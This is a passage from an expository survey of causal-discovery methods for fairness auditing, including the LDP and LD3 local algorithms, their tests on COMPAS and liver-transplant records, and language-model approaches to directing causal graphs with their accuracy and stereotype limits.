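The COMPAS rules reduce the number of graphs from 1,061 to 352. Valério and colleagues measure disagreement on a scale from 0, where the graphs agree on every arrow, to 1, where they are evenly split on every arrow. Overall disagreement falls from 0.59 to 0.26, but disagreement about what race influences rises from 0.26 to 0.33. Even so, for one classifier, 28.8% of favourable predictions for white defendants would switch if the defendants were Black, with an interval of zero width to three decimal places.

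### Penalising unfairness instead of removing columns

Predictors that use only non-descendants sometimes have nothing left to use. In a set of 32,581 loan records that Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) examine in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, every other column is a descendant of age, the protected attribute. Their alternative keeps all the columns and trains the predictor to minimise

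prediction error + λ × |P(Ŷ | do(x₁)) − P(Ŷ | do(x₀))|,

where Ŷ is the prediction and do(x₁) means setting everyone's X to x₁. A larger λ buys more fairness at the cost of accuracy. The underlying criterion, interventional fairness, also lets the analyst declare some columns admissible, such as strength for a construction job. The comparison then holds those columns at fixed values, so influence through them doesn't count as unfair.

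The method treats the prediction as an extra column, with an arrow pointing to it from every other column. When no columns are admissible, the effect of X on the prediction has a single value if and only if X has no undirected lines. Otherwise, the 2024 method averages the unfairness over every permissible way of directing those lines.

Averaging an effect over the possible graphs can hide the worst case. Suppose a predictor uses only status and service in the five-column table. Becoming liberal changes the prediction by 16 points through service if belief influences service, and by 8 points in the same direction through status if belief influences status. The four graphs, in the order of the table above, give effects of 16, 8, 24 and 24 points, which average 18. If belief has no causes, the effect is 24 points, and the average understates it by a quarter.

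*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) penalises the worst case instead, which is 24 points here. The method lists every set of columns that could be the parents of X, estimates the unfairness with each set held fixed, and trains the predictor with a penalty on the largest estimate. This protects against choosing the wrong graph from the class, but it can reduce accuracy to prevent an effect that doesn't exist. *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already used a search around X to handle undirected lines.

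In simulations with 45 columns and many arrows, Chikahara reports unfairness of 0.302 for the 2024 method of Zuo and colleagues, 0.044 for the method of Li and colleagues, and 0.020 for the new method. A model with no fairness penalty scored 0.061, so the method of Zuo and colleagues increased unfairness. Chikahara attributes the increase to undirected lines at X.

### The cost in tests and records

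Forty columns make 780 pairs. Testing each pair with each other column held fixed in turn takes 29,640 tests. Holding two columns fixed at a time takes 548,340 tests, and holding three takes about 6.6 million. PC needs far fewer if each column has only a few neighbours, because it holds fixed only neighbours of the pair. Fairness data may not meet this condition, since sex or race can influence a large share of the columns.

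Each test also needs enough records. Holding five yes-or-no columns fixed splits 1,000 people into 32 groups averaging about 31 people, and many groups will be smaller. Even in a linear model, where the test doesn't have to split people into groups, a test on 1,000 records will fail to detect a partial correlation of 0.06 about half the time at the usual 5% significance level.

One missed link can undo several conclusions. If the sample is too small to show that status influences selection, PC run on the hiring table deletes the line between them, and selection is no longer a collider. The four remaining lines are then all undirected, so it is no longer certain that belief influences selection.

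In Chikahara's simulations, with 15 columns and 5,000 records per data set, the 2024 method of Zuo and colleagues has an unfairness of 0.012 when it is given the true equivalence class and 0.069 when it must learn one. Most of the unfairness in the second case therefore comes from errors in learning the graph, even with five times as many records as in the earlier experiments.

Learning only part of the graph can reduce the number of tests. Zheng and colleagues learn the part around X. With ten columns, their version of Fair has an unfairness of 0.012, compared with 0.058 for the version that learns the whole graph, but their version has a higher prediction error. With forty columns, the two have almost equal unfairness, at 0.025 and 0.026. On a bank's customer records, the two approaches give different answers about whether marital status influences a client's job.

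Chikahara groups the columns into clusters and learns the arrows between them. In simulations with three columns per cluster, this method had an unfairness of 0.060 with 15 columns, compared with 0.069 for the 2024 method of Zuo and colleagues. That difference could easily be chance, given the spread across 20 data sets. The advantage is clearer with 45 columns, at 0.020 compared with 0.040.

Clusters are less useful for labelling columns. The analyst has to choose them so that no loops arise between them, which already takes some causal knowledge. When Chikahara deliberately chose clusters that broke this rule, the method was no fairer with 15 or 30 columns than leaving out X. An arrow from race to a cluster called "background" also doesn't show whether race influences every column in it. If the cluster contains both education and birthplace, one may be a mediator and the other a confounder.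 The standard fairness model is also a graph over clusters, but there the algorithm is supposed to decide which column belongs in which cluster.

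## Algorithms that learn only the roles around the attribute and the outcome

An auditor of a dataset with forty columns needs to know only how each column relates to the protected attribute X and the outcome Y. Local structure-learning algorithms try to learn just these relationships, usually with far fewer conditional independence tests than the PC algorithm needs to learn the whole causal graph.

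Maasch and colleagues devised the eight classes of column for the Local Discovery by Partitioning (LDP) algorithm. Most earlier local methods for choosing an adjustment set assume that the table contains no effects of X, which would rule out mediators in a fairness audit. LDP allows effects of X and tries to find them.

### Sorting eight columns

Take the hiring table again, with political belief as X, selection as Y and one column from each class: socio-economic status, union activism, community service, the month's vacancies, the canvasser's visit, the staff pass, the party newsletter and the last digit of the application number. Suppose that columns in different classes are connected only through belief and selection. If every test gives the right answer, LDP works like this:

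1. Remove any column that is unrelated to both belief and selection. The last digit goes.
2. Look for columns that are unrelated to belief overall but related to it among applicants with the same outcome. Vacancies fit, because belief and vacancies both influence selection, which makes selection a collider. LDP labels vacancies a cause of Y unrelated to X.
3. Look for columns that are related to selection overall but unrelated to it among applicants with the same belief. The newsletter fits. The canvasser's visit does not, because holding belief fixed opens the path visit → belief ← status → selection.
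4. Use vacancies to find columns that come after the decision. Vacancies influence selection, and through it they influence union activism and the staff pass. LDP puts any column related to vacancies into a group called post-treatment. It does the same with any column that stays unrelated to vacancies when belief and selection are both held fixed, since a cause of selection would become related to them.
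5. Test whether each remaining column is still related to selection with belief and all the other remaining columns held fixed. Status and community service are. The visit is not, which makes it a possible instrument.
6. Compare the visit with status and with community service. The visit is unrelated to status overall but related to it among people with the same belief, so status is a confounder. The visit is related to community service overall, so service joins the post-treatment group.
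7. Check that the visit is not itself a confounder. It would be related to a confounder already found if it were, and it is unrelated to status, so LDP labels it an instrument.
8. Test whether the visit is unrelated to selection with belief and status held fixed. It is, so LDP returns status as a valid adjustment set for the total effect.

The last step checks the whole result. Holding belief fixed links the visit to selection through every confounder, and the link disappears only if enough confounders are held fixed too. If the table had no column for status, the visit and selection would stay linked, and LDP would report that it could not identify a valid adjustment set.

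The number of tests LDP runs grows at most with the square of the number of columns, so forty columns require fewer than 2,000 tests. Most of these tests hold only one or two columns fixed, so they need fewer records. The exceptions are the test in step 5, which holds all the remaining columns fixed, and the final check, which holds all the confounders fixed.

### Where the mediators end up

LDP has now found the confounder, but it has grouped the only mediator, community service, with a collider and the staff pass, which is an effect of the outcome. An employer might have to justify using community service, but would not be asked to justify the staff pass, which it issued after the decision.

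The step at which each variable joined the post-treatment group separates the classes only if nothing connects them. Here, union activism and the staff pass joined in step 4, and community service joined in step 6. But suppose the table also has a column for sociability, which makes people do more community service and interview better. Sociability is unrelated to belief and influences selection, so LDP would use it in step 4, just as it uses vacancies. Community service is related to sociability, so it would also join the group in step 4.

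Maasch and colleagues state two conditions under which LDP finds a valid adjustment set:

- C1: the table contains at least one cause of Y that is unrelated to X, such as vacancies.
- C2: the table contains at least one instrument, and every confounder is unrelated to at least one of the instruments.

Labelling confounders, colliders, mediators and instruments correctly also requires that no open paths connect different classes except through X or Y, and that there are no hidden common causes. The labels in steps 1 to 3 need none of these four conditions, because each test involves only X, Y and the column being labelled. The exception is that LDP cannot tell instruments from side effects of X when there are no confounders.

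LDP also assumes that X and Y are related overall. An employer who hires men and women at the same rate would break this assumption, even if the rates were equal because large effects cancelled each other out.

When the extra conditions for labels fail, a confounder can end up among the post-treatment columns. Suppose family wealth influences both political belief and school grades, and grades influence selection. Some pupils also missed a term through illness, which lowered their grades but was unrelated to their political belief. Grades are a confounder because they lie on the backdoor path belief ← wealth → grades → selection. But they are also related to illness, a cause of selection unrelated to belief, so step 4 puts them in the post-treatment group however much data is available.

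The adjustment set is still valid in this example because holding wealth fixed closes the backdoor path by itself. In a simulation with a similar structure, LDP mislabelled a confounder as post-treatment and a collider as a confounder, yet returned a valid adjustment set in 99 of 100 data sets of 5,000 records. Maasch and colleagues therefore describe LDP as mainly a method for finding adjustment sets and urge caution about using its labels for anything else. They leave the problem of efficiently separating confounders, mediators and colliders in arbitrary graphs to future research.

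LDP's confounder label is safer than its other labels. Maasch and colleagues prove that, under C1 and C2, LDP never labels an effect of X a confounder. A column with that label therefore cannot be a mediator, though it may be a harmless collider.

### Tests on known graphs

MILDEW is a benchmark network that models fungicide use against powdery mildew in winter wheat. Maasch and colleagues chose an exposure and an outcome that satisfy LDP's conditions, which left 31 columns to label, two of them confounders. LDP labelled at least 90% of the columns correctly and ran 1,400 to 2,500 times faster than PC. This accuracy applies to a favourable case, and it doesn't measure how well an algorithm would separate mediators from colliders, because LDP does not distinguish between the two.

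The experiments with hidden variables are more informative for fairness work, where tables often lack important causes. The true graph had 18 variables besides X and Y, with several connections between classes. Maasch and colleagues hid up to three of eight common causes at a time and first gave LDP perfect answers to every test. In all 92 cases, the final check passed exactly when LDP's adjustment set was valid. LDP sometimes failed to find a valid set that existed, but it then gave a warning.

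They then hid one variable at a time and generated data sets of 50,000 records. For six of the eight variables, the remaining columns still contained a valid adjustment set, and LDP found one in 99.5% of 600 data sets. For the other two, no valid set existed, and the check failed as it should. PC and FCI, which both succeed with perfect tests, did not return a valid set on samples of this size from the same graph. Both algorithms often missed the line between X and one of the confounders.

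These samples are large compared with most personnel files. The results still suggest that the final check is worth having, because few other methods warn the user when they have failed.

### When X is race or sex

C2 requires a measured cause of X that has no other connection to Y, and race and sex rarely have one.

LDP also accepts proxies of instruments, which share a cause with X instead of causing it. When X is race, a genetic marker may not qualify as such a proxy, because a person inherits it from the same ancestors whose race may have influenced where the family lived and how much money it had. That influence would connect the marker to Y by a path that avoids X.

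The problem is different for sex, because the chromosome that the sperm carried almost completely determines it. Step 6 needs an instrument that varies among people with the same value of X, and this chromosome hardly varies among people of the same sex.

Without an instrument, LDP usually cannot label anything a confounder. A pair of confounders on separate backdoor paths can sometimes substitute for the instrument, but only if one of them has no direct influence on Y. Otherwise, LDP puts every column that is related to X and directly influences Y in the post-treatment group. With race as X, that could put a defendant's age in the same group as their past offences.

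The final check then fails because there is no instrument to test. This happens even if X has no causes and shares none with any column. In that case the whole gap is causal and the correct adjustment set is empty, but LDP would still report that it could not identify one. This is safer than returning a wrong set, but the auditor still doesn't know what to adjust for.

A weak instrument leads to the same kind of error. If the instrument barely influences X and the sample is modest, the test in step 6 will usually miss the instrument's relation to a confounder, and the algorithm will put that confounder in the post-treatment group. So an auditor who treats that group as a list of mediators will tend to count too many.

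### LD3 and the direct causes of the outcome

Some of the same researchers developed another algorithm, local discovery for direct discrimination (LD3), specifically for fairness analysis. It asks only whether X is a parent of Y. Maasch and colleagues describe it as the first local structure-learning method designed for this purpose, and it relies on two assumptions:

- A1: the table contains no effects of Y.
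- A2: the table contains every parent of Y.

In the hiring example, A1 requires the auditor to remove union activism and the staff pass first. LD3 then uses LDP's first three tests to set aside the last digit, the vacancies and the newsletter. Next, it tests whether each remaining column is related to selection, holding fixed belief, vacancies and all the other remaining columns. Status and community service pass this test, so they are parents of selection. LD3 drops the canvasser's visit, which does not pass. A similar test shows that vacancies are a parent too.

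Finally, LD3 holds status and community service fixed and tests whether belief and selection are still related. If they are, belief is a parent of selection, and LD3 reports direct discrimination.

This takes at most five tests per column plus one at the end, or at most 201 tests for forty columns. LD3 needs no instrument, so it can run with race or sex as X. But its main test may hold almost every column fixed, which requires a lot of data. In a simulation based on a model of Tuscan grape production, Maasch and colleagues found that LD3 recovered 55% of the parents from 250 records, 74% from 500 and 95% from 1,000. It never listed a column that was not a parent.

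In an audit, missing a parent can be worse than including an unnecessary variable. If LD3 fails to list community service, the final test doesn't hold service fixed, and the indirect effect through service looks like direct discrimination.

A parent of Y that is missing from the table can cause the same problem. In another simulation, Maasch and colleagues hid one confounder that directly influenced Y, and LD3's adjustment set gave an average estimate of 1.70 for a true direct effect of 1.25. Hiding variables that were not parents of Y left the estimate at 1.25. Hiding a mediator next to Y was also harmless, because LD3 instead listed the column before it on the path. X was a parent of Y in all of these simulations, so they don't measure how often a hidden parent leads to a false finding of discrimination.

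A2 is easiest to defend when Y is the output of a computer program and the auditor has all of its inputs. It is much harder to defend when Y is a human decision. For example, an interviewer may react to an applicant's accent or confidence, which the personnel file is unlikely to record.

### A direct effect that needs no labels

LD3's list of parents mixes confounders with mediators. The algorithm does not separate them, and it doesn't have to, because of the quantity that Maasch and colleagues use to measure direct discrimination.

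The controlled direct effect is the change in the average outcome when X changes from x0 to x1 and everyone's mediators are set to the same value m. It can be different for each m. The weighted controlled direct effect averages it over the values that the mediators take in the whole population:

WCDE = Σ_m Σ_z [P(y | x1, z, m) − P(y | x0, z, m)] P(z) P(m).

Here z stands for the confounders and any other parents of Y that must be held fixed. The direct effect used earlier differs only in that it weights the mediators by P(m | x0, z), their distribution among members of x0 with the same confounder values.

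In the earlier example, the employer's ten-point penalty falls only on liberals who served in the army. With equally large groups, 60% of all applicants are veterans. The weighted controlled direct effect is −0.10 × P(m) if military service is a mediator and −0.10 × P(z) if it is a confounder. Both equal −0.10 × 0.6 = −0.06, whereas the earlier direct effect was −0.08 under one label and −0.06 under the other.

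With several columns, the formula still depends partly on the labels. Suppose half of all applicants are veterans, half are poor, and 40% are both, and the employer imposes a ten-point penalty only on liberals who are both. If poverty is a confounder and military service a mediator, the formula multiplies the two shares and gives the penalty a weight of 0.25, but if both are confounders, the weight is 0.4. An analyst can avoid this by averaging over the combinations that occur in the data, whatever the labels. Linear regression without interactions also avoids it, because it assumes the same penalty for everyone.

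LD3's yes-or-no verdict doesn't depend on the labels, because the final test treats all the parents alike. The test can also detect discrimination that the weighted controlled direct effect misses. Maasch and colleagues warn that this effect can be zero even when there is discrimination, because it averages over subgroups whose effects can cancel, as in the start-up that favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones.

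The remaining limitation, that LD3 cannot tell confounders from mediators, is more serious for a full fairness analysis. In the military service example, the gap is −0.20, and LD3 cannot show how much of the non-direct part is indirect and how much is spurious. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that separating confounders from mediators would allow an analysis of indirect and spurious discrimination.

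### Race and COMPAS scores

Maasch and colleagues tried LD3 on records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white. They examined two outcomes, the risk score from 1 to 10 that the COMPAS tool gave each defendant and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. They had seven other columns to sort and ran each analysis at three significance levels. They compared LD3 with PC and with LDECC, a local algorithm that learns the causes and effects of a chosen column.

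All three algorithms found a direct effect of race on the risk score at every significance level. With the parents LD3 identified, the estimated effect was between 0.66 and 0.70 points. The average scores of Black and white defendants differed by 1.63 points, so about two-fifths of the gap counted as direct.

The developer of COMPAS says that the tool considers criminal history and juvenile delinquency, among other factors, so the researchers could partly check the algorithms' results. LD3 listed a measure of juvenile delinquency as a parent of the score at every level, while PC and LDECC never did. This is good evidence that LD3 found more of the real inputs, but finding them made little difference to the estimate, since PC's shorter lists gave about 0.71.

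The phrase "among other factors" is a reason to be cautious about the direct effect. If COMPAS uses an input that is related to race and missing from the seven columns, A2 is false, and some of that input's effect will look like direct discrimination. Maasch and colleagues note that the question cannot be resolved with these data.

The results for reoffending were less consistent. The table shows whether each algorithm reported an arrow from race to reoffending, and the estimated direct effect, as given in Maasch and colleagues' appendix.

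| Significance level | LD3: arrow from race? | LD3: estimate | PC: arrow from race? | PC: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | no | 0.3 points (p = 0.87) | yes | 5.8 points (p < 0.001) |
| 0.01 | yes | 0.7 points (p = 0.68) | yes | 5.9 points (p < 0.001) |
| 0.05 | yes | 0.5 points (p = 0.77) | yes | 0.4 points (p = 0.80) |

Maasch and colleagues correctly emphasise that LD3's estimate was never significant, but its verdict on whether the arrow exists changed when the significance level rose from 0.005 to 0.01. An auditor who relied on the verdict alone could have reached either conclusion. At the two higher levels, LD3 detected an arrow even though its estimate was not significant. Cancelling effects or a false positive could explain this.

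PC's estimates show how missing a parent can distort the estimated direct effect. At the two stricter levels, PC identified only race and the number of prior offences as parents of reoffending. At the loosest level it added age and sex, and the estimated direct effect of race almost disappeared. Black defendants in these records were on average five years younger than white defendants, so leaving out age probably made an age difference look like a direct effect of race.

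On average, PC and LDECC took 46 times as long as LD3 in the COMPAS experiments. With seven columns, speed hardly matters.

### Sex and liver transplants

For the larger study, on transplants, Maasch and colleagues used national US records of adults on the liver waiting list, with 21,101 patients from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. X was the patient's sex, and Y was whether the patient received a liver. The official policy ranks patients by criteria including medical urgency, compatibility and location. It measures urgency with a score called MELD (model for end-stage liver disease).

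LD3 classified sex as a parent of receiving a liver in both periods and under every setting tested. The weighted controlled direct effect was statistically significant each time, with p-values below 0.005. Its parent sets always included four known policy factors: initial MELD score, initial age, region and whether the patient had an active exception to the usual scoring. They also always included weight and diagnosis, which fits earlier findings that body size and medical condition contribute to the difference between the sexes. Ethnicity, education and payment method also appeared among the parents, and Maasch and colleagues suggest investigating these further.

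PC and LDECC both indicated that sex had a direct effect, but they often left out known policy factors such as the MELD score. PC also produced arrows from weight and height to sex, from blood type to age, and from education to height. An auditor who accepted the arrow from weight to sex would label weight a confounder and count any disadvantage that women suffered because of their weight as spurious. LDECC indicated that receiving a liver influenced other columns, which the researchers knew was impossible in these data.

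PC took between 2,295 and 5,870 times as long as LD3, and LDECC took between 197 and 5,774 times as long.

LD3 avoids PC's strange arrows partly because it does not determine the direction of arrows at X. It lists weight as a parent of the outcome, and the reader has to recognise that sex influences weight. This works well for weight, where the influence is obvious, but is less helpful for education or payment method.

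The evidence for direct discrimination again depends on A2. Doctors may decline a liver because it is too large for a small patient, and the patient's weight is an imperfect measure of whether it will fit. Women are smaller on average, so part of an indirect effect through body size could appear as a direct effect of sex. Maasch and colleagues describe all their findings on real data as preliminary.

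### What the two algorithms could do together

LDP separates confounders from everything that comes after X, and LD3 separates the parents of Y from everything else. A parent of Y that LDP labels post-treatment should therefore be a mediator, since a collider or an effect of Y cannot be a parent of Y. This is an inference from the two papers, and neither tests it. Maasch and colleagues come closest in the appendix on LD3, where they note that LDP's post-treatment group should contain only mediators if Y has no effects in the table. They use this to help find parents of Y and do not report how well it separates mediators from confounders.

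In the hiring example, after removing union activism and the staff pass, the combination gives these labels:

| Column | LDP's label | Parent of selection according to LD3? | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | confounder | yes | confounder |
| Community service | post-treatment | yes | mediator |
| Vacancies | cause of Y unrelated to X | yes | neither |
| Canvasser's visit | instrument | no | neither |
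| Party newsletter | side effect of X | no | neither |
| Last digit | unconnected | no | neither |

This works only if A1, A2, C1 and C2 all hold and no confounder that directly influences Y is related to a column that LDP uses in place of vacancies. School grades in the earlier example break the last condition. They are a parent of selection, and LDP labels them post-treatment because they are related to illness, so the combination would label them a mediator.

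The sizes of the effects survive this mistake even though the label does not. Let p be the values of all the other parents of Y, and let z be the values of the columns in LDP's adjustment set. Among members of x0,

direct effect = Σ_p [P(y | x1, p) − P(y | x0, p)] P(p | x0),

total effect = Σ_z [P(y | x1, z) − P(y | x0, z)] P(z | x0).

The spurious and indirect parts can be calculated by subtraction. Neither formula requires a separate label for each parent. Calculating the direct effect requires only LD3's list, and calculating the total effect requires only a valid adjustment set, which LDP can find even when it mislabels grades.

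For the employer who penalises liberals who served, −0.12 of the gap is spurious if service belongs in the adjustment set and indirect otherwise. LDP could determine which it is if the table also had an instrument and a cause of selection unrelated to politics.

These totals might satisfy an auditor but not a court, because business necessity applies to particular criteria, such as a school grade or a service record. An employer defending one of these criteria needs to know whether it is a mediator.

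For race and sex, the combination usually fails because C2 fails. Every parent of Y that is related to X would then tend to be labelled a mediator, as it would under the view that X has no causes, even though nobody chose that view. LD3 is still useful here because it leaves fewer columns for a person to label. At the strictest significance level, it listed only four parents of the COMPAS score besides race: age, charge degree, juvenile felonies and prior offences. Age cannot be a mediator of race, so the auditor has only three columns left to label.

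### Newer local methods

More recent algorithms relax some of these assumptions. *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-Style Local Causal Discovery* (Loranchet and Assaad, 2025) introduces LocPC, which applies PC's tests only in the neighbourhood of a chosen column. This restriction is difficult because PC may hold fixed the neighbours of either column when it tests whether two columns are directly connected. A version that uses only the neighbours of Y can fail to separate Y from a distant effect of Y, leaving a false line between them.

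Loranchet and Assaad prove that such false neighbours are always descendants of the column being studied. So Y has no false neighbours when the decision comes last, as it usually does in an audit.

A second version, LocPC-CDE, learns only enough of the graph to decide whether data can identify the controlled direct effect. If there are no hidden common causes, data can identify this effect if and only if every line connected to Y has a known direction. Unlike LD3, LocPC-CDE does not require the analyst to know that Y does not cause any other variable in the table.

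Learning only the roles around the attribute and the outcome is easier than labelling each column as a mediator or a confounder. In the five-column hiring table, PC left no undirected line at selection, so the controlled direct effect is identifiable even though status and community service could each be either.

LOAD (local optimal adjustments discovery) is designed to estimate the total effect instead (*Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference*, 2026). It first uses local information to find the causal relation between X and Y and test whether the effect of one on the other is identifiable. If it is, LOAD finds the columns that X might influence, then returns the adjustment set that gives the effect estimate the lowest variance in large samples. In experiments, LOAD handled larger tables than algorithms that learn the whole graph and estimated effects more accurately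 than other local methods.

If the total effect is not identifiable, LOAD returns the adjustment sets that consist of possible parents of X. In the five-column table, these would be status alone, service alone, the newsletter alone or the empty set, because the data don't determine the direction of any of the three lines at belief. An auditor would still have to choose among the same four graphs.

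*From Local to Cluster* (Li, 2026) presents the local-to-cluster method (L2C). L2C starts with any reliable local method that allows for hidden common causes, and uses the patterns around each column to group columns into clusters. It then reduces each cluster to at most three representative columns: one for its outgoing arrows, one for its incoming arrows and one for its hidden common causes with other clusters. It uses these to determine which effects of one cluster on another are identifiable, where an effect is the result of changing every column in the first cluster at once.

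Unlike Chikahara's method, L2C does not need an analyst to choose the clusters. But it does not define them by their relation to X and Y, so a cluster could mix mediators with confounders.

Li also mentions two other local methods from 2026. LCS selects columns for adjustment, and allows for hidden common causes and for tables that include effects of X. LOCALS learns the structure around a column when there are hidden common causes and when the way people came to be included in the data may have distorted the associations. Handling this distortion matters for police and court records.

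## Using language models to supply causal direction

PC left three lines undirected in the five-column hiring table, and one fact, that status comes before belief, was enough to direct them all. A language model can often supply this kind of fact from the column names and a short description of each column, so it might replace the expert where the data leave a direction open. (FairMind uses a language model only to write its report.)

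Most such systems use the model to supply much more than the missing directions. Pairwise querying prompts the model about every pair of columns (780 questions for forty columns) and builds the whole graph from the answers. The breadth-first method that Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed in 2024 prompts it for the columns that have no causes in the table, then for the columns each of those influences, and so on outwards. This takes about one question per column. Neither method uses the data. Two later systems build on this work and test the results on fairness questions.

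### Choosing which pair to ask about

Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, extend the breadth-first method by using data to choose the next question. Their system, which runs on GPT-4, gives each pair of columns a score:

score = w₁ × (mutual information + partial correlation) / 2 + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × 1.5 / (1 + times asked).

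Mutual information measures any kind of association between two columns, and partial correlation measures linear association with other columns held fixed. The confidence term reflects how probable the model's earlier answer about the pair was, and defaults to 0.5. The system picks the pair with the highest score and asks the model to answer yes or no to whether the first column causes the second. If the answer is yes, the system adds an arrow unless it would create a loop. The search stops after a set number of questions or when every remaining score is below a threshold.

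The data affect only which question the system asks the model next. Both measures of association are the same in either direction, so they can't show which column is the cause. No test can remove an arrow the model has approved. If the model would answer yes in both directions, the system keeps whichever arrow it asks about first, because adding the second would create a loop.

Zanna and Sano report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of predicted arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows found). On Child, a 20-column network about heart disease in newborns, their system scored 0.533, compared with 0.341 for GES, 0.261 for the breadth-first method, 0.255 for PC and 0.229 for pairwise querying. But they chose the system's settings by running 1,000 trials and scoring each against the true graph, which an auditor would not have. On a 221-column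 network about nerve pain, the system scored only 0.136.

They then applied the system to the Adult data, with sex, race and age as protected attributes and income as the outcome. In a follow-up, *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2025) generated an artificial version of Adult from a graph they had drawn. They added noise, wrong entries and a hidden common cause that represents privilege. The table counts the paths from protected attributes to income in each graph.

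| Method | Adult: direct | Adult: mediated | Artificial Adult: direct | Artificial Adult: mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | unknown | unknown | 2 | 25 |
| Zanna and Sano's system | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Breadth-first | 0 | 11 | 3 | 44 |
| Pairwise | 3 | 401 | 3 | 222 |
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0 | 45 |

A graph with no mediated paths is hard to believe for the real data, because it implies that sex does not affect income through occupation or working hours. Zanna and Sano acknowledge that the graph also misses race.

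On the artificial data, the new system found exactly the two true direct arrows, from sex and from race. The other two language-model methods added a false arrow from age, and PC and GES found neither of the true ones. However, the new system found only about 3 of the 25 mediated paths. Mediated paths carry 87% of the total effect in the true graph but only 32% in the system's graph. An auditor relying on the system's graph would conclude that most of the disparity was direct discrimination, when most of it ran through mediators.

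Neither study tests whether the system can recognise a confounder. Zanna and Sano count "spurious" paths, but they use the term for paths that start at a protected attribute and never reach the outcome.

### Merging several complete graphs

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, ask the model for whole graphs instead of single arrows. They use GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The prompt describes the medical setting and every column, and asks for direct causes only, no loops, and an arrow only where there is a clear mechanism. The method then works like this:

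1. The model answers the same prompt three times, which gives three complete graphs.
2. A fixed formula ranks the graphs and keeps the best two. It rewards graphs without loops and gives a point for each arrow. It also penalises very dense graphs, but by only half a point per extra arrow, so of two loop-free graphs the one with more arrows always wins.
3. The model merges the two graphs, and the software discards any arrow that appeared in neither.
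4. The model edits the result, deleting weakly justified arrows and adding any that are clearly missing.
5. The software removes any remaining loops, favouring arrows that appeared in more of the three original graphs.

This method takes three requests however many columns there are, and the default version uses no data. Nagesh and colleagues tested it on Child, Asia (an eight-column network about lung disease), and an 11-column graph about Alzheimer's disease. Over five runs on the Alzheimer's graph, its average F1 score was 0.691, compared with 0.653 for the breadth-first method and 0.586 for pairwise querying. On Child, the scores were 0.298, 0.127 and 0.223, in the same order. GES scored 0.650 on the Alzheimer's graph from only 100 records.

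The fairness case study examines how sex affects the score on a test of cognitive ability. In the reference graph for Alzheimer's, the only path from sex to test score goes through brain volume, and the total effect is −0.572. Nagesh and colleagues estimated the effect in each learned graph and checked whether it led to the same conclusion (a negative effect, a positive effect or no effect).

| Method | Runs | Found the true path | Added a false direct arrow | Found no path | Correct verdict |
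|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of thoughts | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth-first | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pairwise | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| GES | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the three language-model methods, the one with the best average F1 score never gave the correct verdict. It found the arrow from brain volume to the test score in every run, but never the arrow from sex to brain volume. Missing one arrow out of 19 hardly changes the F1 score, but missing this one turns brain volume from a mediator into a cause of the test score that is unrelated to sex. GES was right partly by luck. It found nine routes from sex to the test score, and their effects added up to a negative number even though the effect along the true path had the wrong sign.

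All 15 of the initial graphs contained an arrow out of sex, but only one contained the arrow to brain volume. At least one arrow out of sex survived the merging step in four of the five runs. The editing step slightly improved the average F1 score, but it deleted all arrows out of sex in three of those four runs. Nagesh and colleagues suggest keeping arrows out of protected attributes unless the model gives a reason to delete them. This would reduce the risk of wrongly concluding that there is no unfairness, but it would also keep arrows that come from stereotypes.

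### Graphs that the model has seen before

The Asia and Child graphs have been public for decades, so a model may reproduce them from its training data rather than infer them. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues tested this with models such as GPT-4 in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025). Given Asia's name and its list of columns, the model reproduced every arrow. Given only Child's name, it listed all 20 columns, but it did much worse on the arrows. On the newer Alzheimer's graph, it scored zero on both tests. The breadth-first method's F1 score was 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph.

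Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, ran a similar check on 12 open-weight models and six graphs. They found signs of familiarity in five of the 72 model-graph pairs, all involving a version of the Asia graph. The models' main errors also appeared on the other five graphs.

Memorisation is therefore a good reason to ignore high scores on Asia, but it doesn't explain everything the models get right. A company's personnel table has no published graph to reproduce, so a model asked about the table has to rely on what its training data contain about race, sex and work in general.

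### Assumptions about race and sex

Those general claims may be stereotypes, as Zanna and Sano warn. Their artificial data is a weak test for this because they based the true graph on plausible assumptions and earlier fairness papers, so a model can do well just by reproducing those assumptions.

In *BiasCause*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer questions such as which gender is more likely to care for elderly parents, and to draw the causal graph behind each answer. On questions designed to elicit bias, the best model gave an acceptable answer only 13.8% of the time. In nearly all the errors, the graph ran from a protected attribute to an outcome where fairness matters. These models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

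The test also differs in aim from an audit. Xie and colleagues count any path from race to access to education as biased, but in an audit that path may be real, and leaving it out would hide discrimination. A model can therefore mislead an auditor either by repeating stereotypes or by leaving out real paths to avoid them.

It seems safest not to let a language model decide whether there is an arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome. The audit is meant to detect that arrow, and text about employers in general is not evidence about the employer being audited. The model is more useful for simple questions about the other columns. For example, PC produced an arrow from weight to sex in the transplant records, an error any competent model could correct.

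A yes-or-no answer is not enough for harder cases. For example, race and age are associated in court records, but neither causes the other, and Zanna and Sano's prompt has no option for a shared cause. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, a 2025 paper, gives the model seven options, including a possible hidden common cause and several degrees of uncertainty, but its prompt includes an instruction to use the uncertain options sparingly.

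### Names and confidence

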